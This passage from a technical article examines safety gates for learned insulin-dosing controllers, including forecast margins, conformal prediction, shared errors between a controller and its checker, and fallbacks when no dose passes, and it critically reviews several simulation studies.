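where r is the requested dose and the horizon is how far ahead the forecast extends. The floor is usually a little above 70 mg/dL, to leave room for forecast error.

Suppose the example patient is steady at 120, the learned model falsely forecasts 240, and the controller requests 3 units. The gate's forecaster correctly predicts that glucose would stay at 120 without extra insulin. Under the straight-line rule, each unit lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL an hour for four hours, so the lowest forecast over that period is 120 − 40u for a dose of u units. With a floor of 80, the gate cuts the dose to 1 unit. If the controller requests more insulin five minutes later, the forecast already includes that unit, so the gate allows nothing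 more.

If the patient had announced a 60-gram lunch, the forecast would include the food, and the gate would allow all 6 units. But the gate works only if the horizon is long enough for the insulin to act:

| Horizon | Dose allowed when the controller requests 3 units | Nominal glucose after four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 unit | 80 |
| 2 hours | 2 units | 40 |
| 30 minutes | 3 units | 0 |

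Later cycles can withhold basal insulin, which would soften the last two results, but that also takes hours to work.

### A gated controller for virtual adults

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) adds a gate to a reinforcement-learning controller. Every three minutes, the controller can request a bolus of 0 to 3 units, in steps of 0.2, with a short waiting period after each dose. It keeps an average reward for every dose at each combination of glucose level and trend. During training, it draws a random value around each average, with more scatter for doses it has tried less often, and requests the dose with the highest value.

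The gate's forecaster is a neural differential equation, which uses a neural network in place of physiological equations. The network calculates how fast an internal description of the patient is changing. The program then adds up the changes and converts the result into predicted glucose levels for the next 30 minutes.

A dose has to pass two tests, each with a margin for forecast error. The predicted glucose must keep a weighted average above a limit and must not fall too steeply. If the dose fails, the program searches between zero and the requested dose for the largest one that passes, and gives no insulin if it finds none. Fixed rules then cap insulin on board and late-night doses.

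This design has several weak points. Suppose the forecasts for 10, 20 and 30 minutes ahead are 110, 90 and 65, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 95, which is in the safe range, although the patient is about to become hypoglycemic. The test for steep falls may catch this, depending on its threshold. Thirty minutes is also a short horizon for a drug that peaks after about 75 minutes. And the program skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, which is when correction doses tend to be largest.

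Liu and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation, over 14 days with the same four meals each day. The table gives the group averages.

| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Mean glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal boluses with fixed settings | 15.0% | 0.0% | 211.7 |
| PID | 77.6% | 21.8% | 98.5 |
| Predictive control with learned dose selection | 75.9% | 23.1% | 100.5 |
| Gated controller | 83.8% | 8.8% | 123.8 |

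Virtual patients on the gated controller spent about 60 percent less time below 70 than those on the PID controller. They were still below 70 for 8.8 percent of the time, which is more than two hours a day and over twice the recommended limit. The comparison controllers also seem badly tuned, since the PID controller aimed for 120 and left its patients low for more than five hours a day. The paper reports no run with the gate switched off, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

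The abstract gives a time in range of 87.9 percent, which matches the average for the three patients the paper lists individually, not the average for the whole group. For a test on a virtual adult left out of training, Liu and colleagues compare the gated controller's 88.9 percent with 75.1 percent for PID, but the 75.1 percent comes from a different virtual adult. PID achieved 89.3 percent on the adult in the test. The gated controller's advantage there was less time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, at 3.8 percent against 10.0 percent for PID.

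### Safety learned on one patient

A test on one adult can't show how well safety carries over to new patients. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this more thoroughly, also in simulation, with eight "safe" reinforcement-learning algorithms. These algorithms maximize a reward while keeping the average penalty for dangerous states and excessive treatment below a limit for the patients in training.

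Kwon and colleagues trained each algorithm separately for three age groups and three forms of diabetes treatment, using a single virtual patient each time. They then ran the policies on nine other patients per group for seven simulated days. One algorithm failed even on its training patients. The other seven kept blood glucose in range 83 to 89 percent of the time for their training patients but only 74 to 78 percent for new patients, a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. Training on one patient is an extreme case, and the drop might be smaller for a policy trained on hundreds.

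The researchers then added a check on the doses, which they call a shield. Its forecaster combines a set of typical glucose responses in the proportions that best fit the patient's recent data. The shield forecasts two hours of glucose for each of the doses the policy ranks highest, and flags any dose that is forecast to take glucose below 80 or above a ceiling just under 180.

The shield makes a flagged dose less likely but doesn't rule it out. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the dose's score, which divides the odds of choosing that dose by about 150, 22,000 or 3.3 million. If the policy gave a dangerous dose a 90 percent chance and a safe one 10 percent, the smallest penalty would lower the dangerous dose's chance to 6 percent.

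When glucose is already above the ceiling, every dose the shield checks breaks the limit and receives the same penalty, so the published rule, taken literally, can't favor a safe dose over a dangerous one. The forecast check is also turned off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small forecast errors in that range made the shield recommend sugar repeatedly. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule gives sugar and blocks insulin.

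The table compares the shield with a simple rule for two of the better algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, in new patients with type 1 diabetes. Event rates are the paper's own measure, and event rates and time in range don't add up to 100.

| Algorithm and measure | No check | Simple rule | Forecast shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, time in range | 81.7% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| CPO, low-glucose events | 12.4% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
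| CPO, high-glucose events | 0.3% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag, time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| PPO-Lag, low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| PPO-Lag, high-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |

The shield kept glucose in range for more of the time than the simple rule did, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that it is better. But the simple rule led to fewer lows with all eight algorithms, and low glucose can kill faster than high glucose. Besides limiting doses, the rule forced a correction bolus when glucose was above 250 mg/dL and little insulin was on board. The researchers attribute some of the swings between high and low glucose to such corrections. A rule that could only withhold insulin might have performed differently.

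The paper also proves a guarantee for any forecaster that, with probability 1 − α, never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the horizon. If the floor is 70 + ε, any dose that passes keeps glucose at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. For example, if the forecast stays above 80 and is at most 10 too high, the true value stays above 70.

The floor of 80 therefore assumes an ε of 10 mg/dL. On new patients with type 1 diabetes, the forecaster's average error was 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. If those errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, a single forecast would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 27 percent of the time for adults and 40 percent for children. The proof is still correct, but it guarantees very little for these patients. The forecaster also received the time and size of the next scheduled meal, which a real system has only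 if the user enters them.

### When the gate makes the same mistake

A gate helps only if its forecaster is right when the first model is wrong. Suppose both models learned from records in which insulin accompanies food, and both predict that each unit raises glucose by 15 mg/dL. For the 3-unit request, the gate forecasts 120 + 45 = 165 mg/dL and passes the dose. It would also pass a 30-unit request, with a forecast of 570 mg/dL.

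A gate that could raise doses would be even worse. If glucose is 75 and the controller requests no insulin, the forecast is below the floor of 80. The nearest dose that passes is a third of a unit, so the gate would give insulin to a patient who is nearly hypoglycemic. The condition u ≤ r prevents this.

Errors that both forecasts share can cancel nearly all of a gate's benefit. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, each user gets 10.5 dangerous forecasts a year. A gate that misses 1 in 100 of them lets one through about every ten years. If a shared cause makes it miss 9 in 10, more than nine get through every year.

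The obvious way to check one network's forecast is with a second network. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a network to forecast glucose using data from 20 virtual patients. Its error was only 3 mg/dL, partly because 99.75 percent of the readings were in range. But it failed every physiological test the researchers first specified, including one requiring that a large enough insulin dose bring glucose below a set level. Some thresholds may have been too strict, because the network passed several tests under narrower conditions. A larger network passed three tests that the smaller one failed, and failed one that the smaller one passed. Because two networks can have different faults, one may catch some of the other's errors, but if both are trained on the same data, there is no assurance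 that it will catch the important ones.

Testing a controller against a network has the same weakness. In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan trained two networks on the same patient records, one to run in the controller and one to simulate the patient. On average, 2.7 of every 100 simulated runs led to hypoglycemia. They acknowledge that the shared data may have made the results better than they would be in real patients. If both networks underestimate the effect of insulin, an overdose does little harm to the simulated patient.

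A physiological model is more independent, because engineers write the direction of insulin's effect into its equations, but it is hard to fit to an individual patient. According to Dutta and colleagues, one leading model has more than 40 parameters per patient, some of which may change over time, and some of its internal quantities can be measured only with radiological tracer studies.

Fitting the model to ordinary records can reintroduce the shared error. In the *PMB-NN* study described earlier, the fitted equation predicted a fall of at most about 9 mg/dL for 2 units. A gate with that equation and a floor of 80 would let the example patient take almost 9 units at a glucose of 120. The gate should instead base insulin's strength on the patient's clinician-checked correction factor.

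The next table shows three checks on the example patient. The rule, which Kwon and colleagues also used, blocks every bolus when glucose is below 100 and falling.

| Request | Network with the false drug effect | Physiological model with the right strength | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units at a steady 120 | Allows 3 | Allows 1 | Allows 3 |
| 3 units at 95, falling to 85 | Allows 3 | Allows about 0.1 | Blocks |
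| 1 unit at 120 during exercise that doubles insulin's effect | Allows 1 | Allows 1 | Allows 1 |
| 2 units when the sensor shows 200 but glucose is 120 | Allows 2 | Allows 2 | Allows 2 |

The physiological model is the best of the three, and the rule is a useful backup because it needs no forecast. None of the three handles exercise or a false sensor reading, and the GlucOS clamp is also weak in both cases.

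### Putting a number on doubt

If a forecast came with a reliable range, the gate could check the bottom of the range instead of the middle. Quantile forecasts are one way to get such a range. The true reading should fall below a 20 percent quantile only 20 percent of the time. Engineers train a network to predict this quantile using a penalty of 0.8 points for each mg/dL the forecast is too high and 0.2 for each mg/dL it is too low, which pushes the forecast down.

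Some noon readings lead to 120 half the time and to 200 the other half. For these, an ordinary network forecasts 160, so a gate with a floor of 80 would allow 2 units. Using the 20 percent quantile, which is 120, limits the dose to 1 unit.

Dutta and colleagues trained one network to forecast the average glucose level, one for an upper limit and one for a lower limit. Their controller chose insulin so that the lower forecast stayed above 70 and the upper one below 210. They wanted a lower limit that glucose would fall below only 5 percent of the time, but the forecasts of that limit were so poor that they settled for 20 percent. The lower limit is the most important one, but it is also the hardest to estimate because extreme quantiles need many extreme readings and there are few lows to learn from.

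An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, for example ones started from different random values. If five networks forecast blood glucose levels of 118, 120, 121, 160 and 205 for the same patient, their disagreement is a reason to give less insulin. Agreement is weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because all five networks may have learned the same false drug effect.

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin. Engineers run the finished forecaster on cases they kept out of its training and record its largest miss over the horizon in each one. Suppose 19 cases give these errors, in mg/dL:

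2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 23, 25, 40

For 90 percent coverage, the margin is the error in position 18, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. That error is 25, so a forecast of 120 becomes an interval from 95 to 145. For the 3-unit request, the gate can now use the true limit of 70 and subtract the margin from the forecast instead. It requires 120 − 40u − 25 ≥ 70, so it allows about 0.6 units.

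If a new case arises in the same way as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being 25 or less. This guarantee holds for any forecaster, because an inaccurate one gets a wider interval.

But the 90 percent is an average over all cases. If the interval is right 95 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and 45 percent of the time during exercise, and exercise makes up a tenth of cases, the average is still 90 percent. Accuracy can also vary between patients. A margin that suits Kwon and colleagues' virtual adults, with an average error of 13 mg/dL, would be too narrow for their virtual children, with an average error of 30 mg/dL. The guarantee does not cover a patient unlike anyone in the calibration data.

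The controller's own doses can also invalidate the margin. Suppose a forecaster treats insulin as having no effect. Extra doses in the calibration records never exceeded half a unit, so this fault added at most 20 mg/dL to the error, and a margin of 25 covered nearly every case. The controller then requests 3 extra units. The forecast stays at 120, the bottom of the interval is 95, and the gate approves a dose that nominally lowers glucose by 120. The calibration records don't represent this case, because nobody in them took 3 extra units in that situation. Searching through many doses adds to the danger, since a dose is most likely to pass where the forecast happens to be too high.

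Some methods update the margin continually, widening it after a miss. This helps with gradual changes, but the patient has to experience the misses first. Kwon and colleagues note that the formal guarantees of such gates often don't hold when the underlying system changes, as it does with a new patient. Liu and colleagues built a gate with a conformal margin but don't report how often the true glucose stayed within it.

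### When no dose passes

Sometimes no dose passes the gate. If the example patient is at 90 with 1 unit of insulin on board, the forecast reaches 50 even without another dose. The range of possible outcomes can also be so wide that every dose risks either a low or a high.

Dutta and colleagues' controller relaxes its requirements in a fixed order. It drops the upper limit first, because high glucose is less urgent, and then the target for the average. If there is still no solution, it gives basal insulin or none. In the simulations based on patient records, about 6 percent of the calculations ended with zero insulin, which would be about 17 a day at 288 daily cycles.

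Basal insulin is a workable fallback because it keeps the example patient near 120 when nothing else is affecting glucose. But if a false forecast has already added 3 units, the pump should first withhold basal insulin to offset them. That pause needs a time limit and an alarm because it risks ketoacidosis. If the sensor is the problem, the system has no reliable reading to base a pause on, so the usual basal rate is the more sensible default.

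Another option is to consult a different model. In *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Lops, Ramdan and colleagues combined a reinforcement-learning controller with a small language model. When the controller's distribution of possible doses is wide, the final dose is a weighted average, with 40 percent of the weight on the controller's dose and 60 percent on the language model's. Fixed rules suspend insulin when glucose is below 90 mg/dL and limit how fast the insulin rate can change.

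On ten virtual adults, the combination raised average time in range from 71.8 to 86.0 percent and lowered time below 70 from 5.3 to 2.4 percent, though one adult's time below 70 rose from 0.3 to 11.3 percent. The combination also gave about 15 percent more insulin, which Lops and colleagues say may explain part of the gain. They also caution that the spread of doses isn't a formal measure of uncertainty, and that a policy's doses can cluster around a bad one. The language model learned from synthetic examples in which the dose was 0.05 × (glucose − 100) plus random noise, so its fallback dose is roughly a linear function of glucose rather than an expert judgment about insulin.

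Stopping the drug is a far worse fallback for a vasopressor, because a patient who depends on it can die within minutes. Intensive care also has no equivalent of a basal rate that the patient has used for months. A safer default is to hold the current infusion and call a nurse at once, but this fails if the last change was the mistake. The system should then return to the last rate that kept the patient's blood pressure stable, and it needs a separate rule for raising the dose if pressure is already collapsing. The check must catch underdoses too, because a learned sepsis policy that recommends no treatment would pass a check that only looks for overdoses.

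Engineers can use a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim with evidence, to explain how these parts are supposed to keep a patient safe. Bagheri and colleagues wrote one for an insulin system with a learned forecaster. They split the main claim in two, arguing that the forecaster is safe and that the controller is safe if the forecasts are accurate. One requirement is that the system interrupt itself safely when it can't guarantee trustworthy control.

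Writing the argument down exposed gaps. The training data contained no exercise, no elderly patients and very few highs or lows, and the forecaster had failed its first physiological tests. Bagheri and colleagues developed the claim about how engineers build the forecaster but not the claim that it remains safe in use, which would cover a gate and its fallback. To support that second claim, a manufacturer would have to show how often the gate misses a dangerous dose, how often it blocks a necessary one, and what happens to the patient while the fallback runs.
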